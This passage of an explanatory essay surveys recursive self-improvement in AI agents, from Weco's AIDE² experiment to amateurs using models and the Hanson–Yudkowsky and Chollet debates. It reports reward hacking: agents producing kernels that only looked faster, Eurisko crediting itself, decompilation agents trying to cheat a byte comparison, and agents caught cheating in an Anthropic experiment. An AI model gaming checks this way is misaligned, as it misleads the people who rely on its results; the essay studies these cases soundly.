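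The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposals, of which the outer loop accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which its staff spent two years developing, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Using hidden data mattered a lot, because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that ran well enough to be graded had beaten the current agent on the public score. A loop that relied on that score might have kept them.

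The agent that proposed the rewrites saw the grades, so over 99 proposals its rewrites could have become tailored even to the hidden data. The researchers therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that the run had not used.

| Benchmark | Seed | Final agent | Weco's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming-contest puzzles) | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
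| FML-Bench (changes to research code, % improvement) | 15.0 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (improvement in forecasts) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly beat the seed on all four benchmarks. Its advantage over Weco's agent is less consistent. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the gap is about the size of the margin of error or smaller. On the contest puzzles, Weco's agent did no better than the seed, so it was a weak baseline there. The weather benchmark is a single task, which each agent attempted three times. Even so, the final agent found much the same improvement to the forecasting program every time, while the seed and Weco's agent each found a comparable one at most once. None of the training tasks involved weather, which suggests that the agent had become better at improving code in general.

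Two repeats of the whole experiment produced only two and four accepted rewrites. The outside tests used agents from the run that produced seven, so they may overstate a typical run's results. Some rejected agents also fell short by less than the grade varies between attempts. Luck can build up within a run, because an agent that wins by chance becomes the basis for all later agents.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, measured this problem in simpler systems that keep notes on past tasks but don't change their code. In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more from run to run with the self-improvement loop than without it. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that the method will succeed again, and an amateur who can afford only one run would be taking a considerable risk.

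### Who improved the agent

Weco made the seed of AIDE² deliberately simple by removing the specialised parts of an earlier agent built for machine learning, so that it would suit a wider range of tasks. The seed always built on its highest-scoring solution. On one contest puzzle, nearly everything it tried descended from a single first draft. It also put the full history of its attempts into most of its requests to the model, so the requests grew longer and more expensive as it worked.

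The rewritten agent corrected both faults. It divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewriting, and every five steps it continues the best solution so far with a different strategy. It also replaces the history with a short summary. On two of the benchmarks, this made its requests about fifty times shorter than the seed's by the end of a run, which left money for more attempts. If at least 15% of its attempts have crashed, it adds the most common error messages to the summary.

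A good engineer might have made the same changes, and engineers had already thought of most of the ideas. The method for choosing among strategies comes from a 2002 paper. Srikanth and colleagues also list ten kinds of rejected proposal, and could match all but one to an established technique. The loop selected and combined published ideas, which the models had learned from their training text. Somebody who had never heard of those techniques could have ended up with an agent that used them, which is a real achievement, but the skill came from other people's research.

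The outer loop had more direct expert help. Weco's own agent made every rewrite in the main run, using Claude Opus 4.7, a leading model from Anthropic. The inner agent used a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash. Both models stayed the same throughout. The experiment therefore shows that a simple seed can become better than a carefully engineered agent when the engineered agent does the rewriting, but not how much the seed could have improved by rewriting itself.

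This affects whether the process counts as recursive self-improvement. The researchers say it does, because each accepted agent becomes the starting point for the next rewrite. Yampolskiy's stricter definition requires each improved version to make the next improvement. In the main run none of them did, because a separate system that never changed did all the rewriting.

The researchers therefore ran what they call an ignition test, in which an improved agent took over as the surgeon. The best agent from the first half of the main run drove three new 50-step runs, and Weco's own agent drove three others. All six runs started from the same inner agent. Final grades averaged 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with Weco's. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for Weco's, but the individual runs varied too much for the researchers to conclude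 that it was faster.

If an agent became better at its tasks but no better at making improvements, the system would become more capable without progressing any faster. If it became better at both, each round could make the next one easier, as Good imagined. The ignition test can't distinguish these cases, but it suggests that an agent grown from a simple seed could do the rewriting about as well as one that experts had spent two years on. This is the experiment's most encouraging result for an unskilled creator. A more decisive test would need many more runs, which the researchers say would be prohibitively expensive.

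### How capable the starting model has to be

If a model can repair a poor harness, the seed mainly needs a good enough model. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, looked for the minimum ability a model needs, using puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Their system trains the model instead of rewriting its harness. The model solves puzzles, judges its own solutions several times and learns to prefer the ones it usually approved, without being given the right answers.

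A model with one billion adjustable numbers improved only from 7.8% of puzzles correct to 8.4%, while one with four billion went from 31.0% to 40.7%. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model has to solve about 30% of the puzzles at the start, because below that level its mistaken judgements outweigh the correct ones. But they tested no model that started between 8% and 31%, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. The 30% figure also applies only to these puzzles. The researchers warn that smaller models in particular may judge solutions wrongly or inconsistently, and that the system then trains on those mistakes.

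Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, showed small models their own wrong reasoning along with the correct answer and asked them to write a hint for a second attempt. Even with the answer, the models failed to identify what their reasoning had missed, and longer hints tended to go with wrong final answers. Larger models can also have trouble with their own work. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that correct an error in a user's text but miss the identical error in their own. A system that relies on its model to notice its faults may therefore need a more capable model than a system that finds them by running a test.

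Above the minimum, a model's size and first results do not reliably predict how well it will do after its code is rewritten. The Qwen model that Liu and colleagues used outscored GPT-5 on Polyglot with its rewritten harness, although GPT-5 is by one estimate about 117 times as large. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) compares models more directly. AI models wrote programs to make a robot do delicate jobs such as plugging in a USB cable, then revised the programs twice after seeing the results. Four of the models started with success rates between 43% and 45%. After two revisions, Claude Opus 5 reached 74% and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 64%, but GPT-6 Astra reached 48% and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 46%.

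All four were recent models from leading companies, so writing a decent first version and working out what is wrong with it seem to be different abilities. This means a creator can't reliably pick the better model for a self-improving system from its initial score. But a short trial with each model is enough to find out. The school secretary could let several rented models work on her timetable for an evening and compare the number of clashes. Being willing to experiment may help a creator more with this decision than knowing how to program.

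### The limit set by an unchanging model

A system that never retrains its model should eventually stop improving, however good the model is. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the harness to his workshop. Better tools let him do more with the same hands, but changing the workshop doesn't make his hands more skilled.

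Their mathematical argument is short. Suppose a system's quality starts at V₀, and that no harness the model can build would raise it above V*. If round t improves the quality by η_t, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ V* − V₀

A system that starts at 0.5 with a ceiling of 0.9 can gain at most 0.4 in total, so its gains each round must shrink towards zero. They needn't shrink steadily, and a new tool could produce a large jump after many small steps.

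The inequality is true, but it follows from the assumption that a ceiling exists, and it doesn't show how high the ceiling is. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues state that they assumed the ceiling, and they proposed an experiment to test their account but did not run it. It is also unclear what belongs in the workshop. A model that can write and run any code could, given enough chips, write a program that learns chess from self-play as AlphaZero did, and the system would then play far better than the model could alone. The ceiling therefore has to include everything the model can build, which might one day include a better model.

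Experiments suggest that a good harness can make up for a weaker model, but only on some tasks. Weco tested its final agent and its seed agent with several models, giving each agent $20 a run. On the contest puzzles, the final agent scored 1858 with Gemini 3 Flash, while the seed agent scored 1796 with the much stronger Claude Fable 5. On the machine-learning competitions, the improved harness gave Fable 5 no advantage beyond the margin of error.

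A weaker model may also redesign its harness poorly if given the freedom to do so. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model designed its own improvement process as it went along. With a strong model, this process beat the ones people had designed, but with a medium model it did worse. A less capable system therefore needs more guidance from its creator, so an unskilled creator needs an excellent model, while a modest one may be enough for a skilled creator.

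Adding more copies of the model doesn't improve the best possible results much either. Choosing the best result from several agents can do no better than the best agent, although it may get there sooner. A majority vote can do better but, as with the chess models, only if its members fail on different problems. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents from one model family on 55 software problems, and more than half of the agents failed on each of 23 problems. At least one problem was too hard for all 30. Overcoming these shared failures takes a different or newly trained model, and AI companies have begun to automate parts of developing models as well.

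### What the creator still decides

The creator's choice of verifier can affect a system long after the seed is gone, including in ways that nobody measured. Srikanth and colleagues checked whether their agents had become more prone to reward hacking, or raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. They had the agents speed up kernels, small programs that each do one calculation on a graphics chip. The main run had not included this kind of task.

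The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then used the kernels to train real neural networks. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel had seemed at least slightly faster but then crashed or lost more than half of its speed advantage. The seed did this in 55% of cases, Weco's own agent in 39%, and the final agent in 32%.

There were only 38 cases, so the fall from 55% to 32% is a drop from 21 cases to 12, and the final agent's lead over Weco's is just three cases. The fall is still surprising, because selecting for high scores might be expected to produce agents that are better at inflating them. The hidden grade probably helped, since an agent gained nothing by improving only its public score. The final agent also includes a reminder in every request for code that a hidden test will decide the result. But the researchers couldn't tell which rewrites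 caused the change, and they didn't run the natural comparison, a version that selected agents by the public score.

If this explanation is right, a decision people made before the run changed how the agents behaved on a task those people had never included. Eurisko shows the opposite effect. Its recorded values gave credit to anything whose name was on a successful concept, and it produced a heuristic that wrote its own name on successful concepts.

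The agents in AIDE² could affect the verifier to some extent. One task had a faulty scoring script that crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent contains a patch that prevents this. The patch was a legitimate fix, but it may account for some of the rise in the grade, since an agent with the patch no longer loses all its marks for one failure. An agent able to repair a test might also be able to weaken it, and a creator would have to read the code to know which had happened. That is hard even for experts. Weco's researchers describe the final agent as difficult to interpret, and one of its rules, meant to avoid solutions that had scored well by luck, never changed which solution it chose.

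Some systems rely much less on a verifier. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, built one that never tests its new versions on programming problems while it is improving. The model reads the agent's code, proposes several improvements and writes each one separately. It then compares the results and combines those that fit together. This raised the agent's score on 60 software problems from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% with testing, a difference of less than one problem.

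This weakens the case that a creator has to supply a good score. Outside checks are still needed, because the new system ran automatic tests to make sure each version worked as a program, and its performance collapsed when the researchers removed those tests. Its success probably also depends on the subject. A leading model can recognise many improvements to a coding agent without measuring them, because it has read a great deal about what makes one good. It would lack that advantage at the secretary's school, where it hasn't read about details such as which teachers share a car.

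Leaving out such facts can make a self-improving system worse. Some of the agents that Ye and colleagues studied could use only a web browser, but nobody had given this information to the part of the system that wrote their notes. The notes kept recommending methods that required running code, and the agents carried this bad advice into later tasks. The order of the tasks also mattered. In the usual order, which happened to run from easy to hard, one method improved the success rate by 1.5 percentage points. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the rate fell by 4.5 points. More detailed instructions and feedback recovered about a third of the loss.

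These precautions don't require a perfect verifier, which is impossible in general, and some of them take little technical skill. The secretary could copy Weco's hidden grade by letting her system practise on last year's lists of teachers and rooms and accepting a new version only if it also does well on the lists from the year before. That would catch a program that had only adapted to last year's details, but the empty timetable would still pass, because both years' tests would count only clashes.

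## People with little skill who build with capable AI

Expert programmers ran all of those experiments and could read the code when something went wrong, which the secretary can't do. Since 2023, however, people without that kind of training have used language models to build software and prove theorems. Each case is only an anecdote, but it shows fairly precisely what the person could do and what they needed from somebody else.

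### An investor's self-building agent

Yohei Nakajima, a partner in a small venture-capital firm, built BabyAGI in March 2023. It pursues a goal by keeping a list of tasks. A language model does the first task and suggests new ones based on the result, the program reorders the list, and the cycle repeats without supervision. Nakajima told Fortune (2023) that he was primarily an investor, not a software developer, and that he was new to GitHub, the website where programmers share code. According to the start-up programme Alchemist Accelerator, he had studied economics and had never written Python, the language he used for BabyAGI, before AI tools became available.

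He wasn't a complete beginner. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, a podcast episode, gives much of the credit to his skill with no-code tools, which let people assemble software from ready-made parts. Using them had accustomed him to breaking a job into steps that a computer can follow. He also later recognised that his prototype would work better as an agent for general tasks, although he had set out to automate an entire company after seeing people ask ChatGPT to act as their business partner.

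The first BabyAGI could add to its list of tasks but not to its own code. Nakajima changed this in 2024 with BabyAGI 2. In *BabyAGI*, the project's page on the Python software site PyPI, he writes that the best approach is to build "the simplest thing that can build itself". The program stores its functions, short reusable pieces of code, in a database. According to IBM's *What is BabyAGI?*, the agent can load, run and update them. SourcePulse's *babyagi-2o* describes a smaller version, BabyAGI 2o, that writes a new function when a task needs one, installs any extra software and tries again after an error.

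Lenat had to design a new language before Eurisko could usefully alter its own rules. Nakajima needed much less skill to get a program to write working functions for itself, because the model could already write Python. But an error shows only that a function doesn't run, and a function that runs may still do the wrong thing. A program with no score for its finished work could therefore add functions for months without getting better at anything.

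Alchemist Accelerator credits BabyAGI with influencing thousands of developers, which suggests that the idea was good but not that the program did its tasks well. In a warning that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, Nakajima told users that he had never held a job as a developer, and that the code was for experienced developers to play with, not for production use. BabyAGI is good evidence that somebody without training can start a system that modifies itself, but it provides almost no evidence about how capable such a system can become.

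### A proof from one request

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because a proof is right or wrong regardless of who obtained it. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes Liam Price, a 23-year-old from southwest England who has no formal training in mathematics and hasn't been to university. In April 2026 he gave GPT-5.4 Pro, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, a problem that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and two colleagues had posed in 1966. According to a copy of the request that a reader posted in pr337h4m's forum thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, Price told the model not to search the internet, asked for a full proof or disproof, and added that this might need creative ideas. The model worked for 80 minutes.

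The problem is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no number divides another. The set {4, 6, 9} is primitive, but {3, 6} isn't. A set A of numbers greater than 1 has the score

f(A) = Σ 1/(a log a)

where the sum runs over every number a in the set and log is the natural logarithm. The set of all primes has the highest score of any primitive set, about 1.64. Erdős and his colleagues conjectured that if every number in the set is very large, the score can't be much more than 1. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford University, had proved a limit of about 1.399 and could get no further.

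*Primitive Sets and von Mangoldt Chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) develops the model's idea into a general method. The method divides a number n by a randomly chosen factor, then does the same to the result until it reaches 1. Each factor must be a power of a single prime p, and is chosen with probability log p / log n. From 12, for example, the next number is 6 or 3 with a probability of about 28% each, or 4 with about 44%.

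Every number in the resulting chain divides the numbers before it, so a chain can include at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities that a random chain passes through each member therefore add up to at most 1. With suitable starting numbers, the chain passes through a large number a with probability at least roughly 1/(a log a). The score is the sum of 1/(a log a) over the set's members, so it can't be much more than 1.

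The formula behind those probabilities was well known in neighbouring parts of mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao said in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that everybody who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves, the first of which was a slight wrong turn. Like Ashby's father, who lets his son learn from the results, Price didn't pass on the experts' mistake, because he didn't know the problem's history.

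He also couldn't judge the answer, which he said only looked right. He sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge, who realised it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman called the model's original proof "quite poor" and said an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened it. Barreto used a company's software to translate the proof into Lean and check it. The experts also used the method to settle a second conjecture from 1966 and to give a shorter proof of a result that Lichtman had first proved in his doctoral thesis.

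Price chose the problem, wrote the request and passed on the answer. The model did the mathematics but did not improve itself, and other people confirmed that the answer was correct and important. An untrained person working alone might have had the same proof and been unable to tell it from a convincing but wrong one.

Such failures are common. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems in which only one or two in a hundred succeeded. At that rate, somebody who tried a hundred problems would have to find one or two correct answers among at least 98 wrong or incomplete ones. Price and Barreto deal with this by asking ChatGPT to find errors in its own proofs and try again until it finds none. This check is useful but can't replace Lean or an expert. Castelvecchi reports that models still miss many errors this way and flag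 others that don't exist.

Tao has warned on social media that the successes people hear about are a biased sample, because people who make no progress have little reason to report it and such reports rarely spread. Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look. According to The Decoder, nobody had seriously tried many of the easier Erdős problems, and several supposedly open ones already had published solutions. Problem 1196 was an exception, since prominent mathematicians had tried and failed to solve it.

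Mathematicians who tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and revise programs, avoided some of this bias by reporting its failures too. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), they tried 67 problems, many outside their specialities. The system slightly improved on the best known answer for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said an expert in the right area might have needed months for a result that took the team a day or two. AI therefore made up for much of the specialist knowledge they lacked, but they were professional mathematicians who knew how to state a problem and test an answer.

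A more extreme case is Jung Gi-hyo, a ninth grader in South Korea who published a paper in October 2026 about a solid with 62 faces. Many solids, including the cube, have room for a hole through which an identical copy can pass. Jung used code written by Claude to prove that this solid has no room for such a hole, and the calculations took about 38 hours on his laptop. He told Korea JoongAng Daily (*15-year-old claims AI helped crack 300-year-old math puzzle*) that he couldn't verify every detail himself. He trusted the conclusion because another paper had reached it by a different approach at about the same time.

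Jung chose the topic and direction without a professor's help, so he had some of the skills of a researcher. But he believed his own result because somebody else agreed with it. Seo In-suk, a mathematician at Seoul National University, objected that an author must understand every part of a paper and be able to answer questions about it. That is a reasonable standard for giving credit, but it doesn't affect whether the solid has room for the hole, and a creator who only wants a system that works may not care about credit.

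### Rebuilding games from machine code

Programmers write a video game in a readable language, which is then translated into machine code, a long series of numbers that a processor can follow but people can hardly read. Some hobbyists try to reconstruct the readable text from the finished game. In matching decompilation, the new text must produce exactly the same machine code as the original game. This used to take a solid understanding of programming and a lot of trial and error, according to Engadget's *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*.

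A group of hobbyists began rebuilding Nintendo's fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee* in July 2020 and finished more than six years later. PlayGround.ru's *Исходный код культового файтинга Super Smash Bros. Melee полностью декомпилировали* reports that OpenAI's Astra model completed the last sections and that the result matches the original byte for byte. A developer known as banteg said that Astra had solved in a day problems that specialists had worked on for months. He thought the work suited AI because a program can check each attempt by comparing its machine code with the original's.

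The people behind that project were skilled, but others could now do similar work without much skill. Luke Street, who ran decomp.dev, a website that tracked the progress of game decompilation projects, announced in October 2026 that he was closing its public index and leaderboard. He complained that people were copying unfinished projects and using AI to complete them. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* reports his view that anybody with an AI subscription can now make a basic PC version of a console game, often without understanding the code.

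Many of these people skip decompilation and use a tool that translates machine code directly into a form that a modern PC can run, without producing readable text. GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* says that AI has lowered the barrier to making such versions from "low" to "essentially nonexistent". The results are hard to extend with new features, and they rely on tools that skilled people wrote. The models' ability also came partly from earlier hobbyists. According to Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*, models released in early 2026 knew the community's tools without any explanation, and Street concluded from this that AI companies were training models on this kind of work.

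People still need skill when an exact check measures only part of what they want. Tom's Hardware reports that a model working without guidance can write code that produces the right machine code but would never pass for the original programmers' work. The check compares only the machine code, but the hobbyists wanted source code that people could learn from. In a project to rebuild *Modern Warfare 2*, the agents even tried to cheat the comparison. Maurice Heumann, who ran the project, had to change his approach, but a beginner might have believed the perfect score.

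The models got better at this work during 2026 because companies released new versions, not because the models improved themselves. A hobbyist who learned nothing all year would still have got better results in October than in March, so the creator's skill was a poor guide to the quality of the result.

### How much the user's skill still matters

Case reports can't show how much better an expert would have done with the same model. Anthropic's reports on Claude usage cover far more people. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for six months or more had a success rate 10% higher than newer users, even after accounting for the kind of task, the country and other factors.

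Practice may explain this difference, but early users may also have already been good with computers. People who kept failing may have stopped using Claude, which would leave the more successful ones in the experienced group. Following the same users from their first day, including those who gave up, would help separate these explanations. The difference is also modest. If newer users succeeded in 60% of conversations, a 10% higher rate would be 66%.

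Anthropic also estimated how many years of education somebody would need to understand a user's request and the AI's answer, according to The Decoder. SaaStr, a business website, reports this comparison as a correlation of more than 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match, between the sophistication of a request and the quality of the answer. It concludes that skill at writing requests is a huge advantage, but Anthropic didn't measure quality in this comparison.

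A correlation of this kind would appear even if Claude answered everybody equally well. A lawyer who asks about a contract gets an answer full of legal terms, and a child who asks why the sky is blue gets a simple one, but both answers may be correct. Another problem with the measure is that most of the sophistication in Price's request came from the text of Erdős's problem, which Price had copied, so a rating of the request would reflect Erdős's education more than Price's. To measure the effect of skill, researchers would have to give people with different levels of training the same job and model, then have somebody grade the results without knowing who produced them.

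AI assistance narrowed the gap between beginners and experts in a study of 5,172 customer support agents, cited in Eurasia Review's *Moore's Law And The Price Of A Useful Answer*. With AI, the agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, but experienced agents gained less and the quality of their work fell slightly. AI may also narrow the gap in programming, but many support questions are familiar and have known answers, whereas someone who starts a self-improving system has to decide what it should do and how to test it.

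The cases suggest that AI has reduced the need for skill in writing code or mathematics much more than the need for skill in judging it. Nakajima, Price and Jung could get a model to write code or mathematics that they couldn't have written themselves, but they still depended on experts, other papers or formal checks to judge the result. Street, who has spent years building decompilation tools, thinks that AI speeds up the work most when people guide it and review the code. Review was also needed in Anthropic's experiment with AI researchers, where people had to catch the agents cheating.

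### Why it has become easier to begin

Nakajima had to put together his own agent in 2023. By 2026 a person could describe a program in ordinary language to a coding agent, which would write it, run it and fix the errors. The person no longer had to know a programming language or work out which tools to use. The agent could also explain its code, although a beginner might struggle to tell whether the explanation was right.

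Downloadable models have also made it easier for people with little skill to build with capable AI. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy without an account or permission for each request. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best downloadable models that run on a single consumer graphics card were at most about a year behind the leading models. An amateur who can wait a year can therefore have much of today's best performance at home.

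People who rent AI have benefited from falling prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on a test of doctoral-level science at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

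One of the cheaper experiments with a self-rewriting coding agent cost about $150. If the price fell at the average rate, the same run would cost about $12 after one year and less than a dollar after two. Prices fall about 75-fold a year soon after a new level of performance appears, but only about five-fold a year two years later. An amateur therefore saves a lot by waiting a few months, and less with each month after that.

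These figures are less certain than they look. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* points out that Epoch AI assumed a user who always switches to the cheapest suitable model, which real users don't do. Companies may also train models specifically for well-known tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only about three-fold on another. Prices have clearly fallen very quickly, but the rate varies with the kind of work.

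Falling AI prices reduce the need for skill as well as money. A beginner who can't work out why a run failed can start another, and at low enough prices may be able to afford hundreds. This helps only if checking the results is cheap too. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that the cost of completed, checkable work includes retries, tests and the person who approves the result, so it probably falls much more slowly than AI prices. In Price's case, the answer took one request and 80 minutes, but understanding it took help from some of the few people in the world who knew the subject well.

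The cost of building a leading model, by contrast, has risen. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites an estimate that training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. It has therefore become much easier to build on somebody else's model, but much harder to make a leading one. The people who train these models are highly skilled, so the cases in which amateurs succeeded are little evidence of what an amateur could do without their work.

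Yudkowsky anticipated the worry about this trend in 2008, when he joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. He meant that more powerful computers let people build AI with less understanding of what they are doing. The recent cases support the general direction, but the joke's figure is a poor measure of the trend.

IQ scores cluster around an average of 100, so the number of people added by a one-point drop in the minimum depends on where the minimum was. At Yudkowsky's rate, it would have fallen by 12 points between 2008 and 2026. If it started at 145, the share of people above it would have risen about tenfold, from one in 740 to one in 72. If it started at 115, the share would have less than tripled, from 16% to 42%. Nobody knows where it started, or whether a single minimum exists.

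It would be more useful to measure how much training somebody needs to get a particular result than to measure IQ. IQ is the wrong quantity because Nakajima and Price may well have high IQs, but they lacked training. By April 2026, somebody with no mathematical training could obtain a proof for Erdős's problem, but understanding the first draft still took an expert.

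## How much engineering by other people the system still needs

Liam Price's proof depended on a company's model and on several people who knew more mathematics than he did. People who hold the dependence claim see this reliance on others everywhere. A modern product draws on thousands of specialists who mostly don't know one another, and many of its improvements come from outside the firm that sells it. The school secretary's script can rewrite its own forty lines, but it can't improve the model, the chips or the programming language. If most of its ability comes from those, rewriting its own code affects only a small part of that ability, and in the long run the script will improve about as fast as other people improve the rest.

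### One project against the rest of the world

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson defended a view like this against Eliezer Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. They disagreed about whether a small project with a self-improving AI could overtake the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky thought it could, and that the decisive stage might take weeks or hours rather than years.

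Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that planned to develop tools for improving one another and keep them to itself until they were good enough for it to take over much of the world economy. He thought investors should be sceptical. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but a firm gets most of the tools it needs from other firms, whose slower progress would soon hold UberTool back. A firm also usually earns more by selling its best tools than by hiding them, and its customers then catch up.

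Hanson's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his group to use its tools to build better tools, which he called bootstrapping. The group was years ahead of its time, but it never built a growing lead over the rest of the industry. Other companies adopted its ideas and made most of the money.

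Hanson also thought that AI programs mainly lacked knowledge. After Eurisko, Lenat had concluded that programs learn slowly because they know so little, and he started Cyc, a project in which people typed common-sense facts into a computer. Hanson admired Cyc. If intelligence is mostly a matter of having a lot of knowledge, a small team is unlikely to collect that knowledge faster than everybody else.

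Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project wasn't recursive enough. A mouse makes it easier to edit a document, but whoever invents the next tool still has the same brain. An AI that improved its own thinking would be improving the inventor itself. His main evidence was that human brains are only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and have much the same structure, yet people overtook every other species without trading with any of them. He also expected AI systems of different designs to have trouble using one another's knowledge, so they would gain less from trade.

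Each man was right about part of what followed. Language models learned from a general training procedure, as Yudkowsky would have expected, rather than from facts people typed in one at a time. But millions of people wrote the text they learned from, and knowledge turned out to pass easily between systems, because a company can train one model on another's output. American companies are also only several months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*.

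So far, the development of AI looks more like Hanson's economy than like a small project getting ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky could still be right, because his prediction was about a system that can redesign its own thinking without much help, and nobody has announced one. But the development so far is evidence against the idea that an amateur working alone could build such a system first.

### Chollet's case that civilisation builds AI

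In 2017, François Chollet, the AI researcher who created Keras, a widely used set of tools for building neural networks, argued more broadly that intelligence can't grow much by itself because it depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

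Chollet began with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He inferred that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky's answer uses a coin that may be biased. A simple rule, due to the mathematician Laplace, puts the probability of heads after M heads and N tails at

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule puts the chance of heads at about two thirds. Averaged over every possible sequence of tosses, it does no better than guessing, because most sequences have no pattern. But for a real coin with a steady bias, it soon gets close to the right answer, whatever the bias is. The theorem gives equal weight to all conceivable worlds, while people and machines need to do well only in this one, which is full of patterns. Yudkowsky clearly has the stronger argument on this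 point.

Chollet next argued that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive long, and that a clever child who grows up in the jungle becomes "but a hairless ape". Yudkowsky agreed that every mind needs some experience, but objected that this doesn't establish how much. An AI might learn to use eight arms in three days. Chollet's jungle child illustrates well how much people owe to others, since the same brain achieves far more with schooling. But a language model has already had something like that schooling by the time anyone rents it.

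Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are all nearly the same, so we can learn little from differences between people about what a very different mind could do. Similarly, the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket didn't mean that humans couldn't reach the Moon.

Chollet wrote in his essay that civilisation will create superhuman AI, "not you, nor me, nor any individual". He concluded that because no single person could do it, no single AI could build an AI greater than itself. Yudkowsky said this conclusion also depends on the premise that once civilisation has worked hard on a problem, no single agent can get much further alone. Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero are counterexamples to that premise. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of players who chose their moves together online,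 which Yudkowsky took as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently.

Yudkowsky's examples refute Chollet's claim that one system can't surpass civilisation at something, but they don't refute the dependence claim. Kasparov had learned from centuries of other people's chess. AlphaGo Zero passed all human knowledge of Go in three days and no longer needed it, but it still depended on what people knew about building computers and training networks. It ran on Google's chips and used a design that had taken DeepMind's engineers years to reach.

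Chollet's argument also does little to support the claim that a creator's skill limits a self-improving AI, because one person's skill can't be the limit if no individual builds the AI.

### How much one faster part speeds up the whole

Chollet's last main argument was that when one part of a system improves itself, the other parts become bottlenecks, and that this is why science progresses steadily instead of exploding. Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time because people find ways around bottlenecks. That refutes Chollet's general claim that such systems can't grow exponentially. But exponential growth needn't be explosive. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

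A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, makes the disagreement more precise. If a fraction f of some work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If half the work becomes a thousand times as fast, the whole job still takes just over half as long as before, because the other half is no faster.

Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times as fast, with ordinary access to computers but no new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that their research might go 50 times as fast. If only the thinking sped up, it would have to make up about 98% of the time research takes now to allow that gain. If it made up 80%, research would go slightly less than five times as fast. He expected the researchers to avoid some of the waiting by running smaller experiments, which is reasonable, but nobody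 knows how small the experiments could be and still be informative.

The two men therefore disagreed partly about the share of AI research that AI can speed up. Companies could measure this share, but in 2017 neither man had any data on it.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

According to Anthropic figures reported in Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its working systems in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before early 2025. Anthropic's securities filing in October 2026 put the figure for September at over 90%. Because Claude is Anthropic's own product, it is the closest publicly documented example of a self-improving system.

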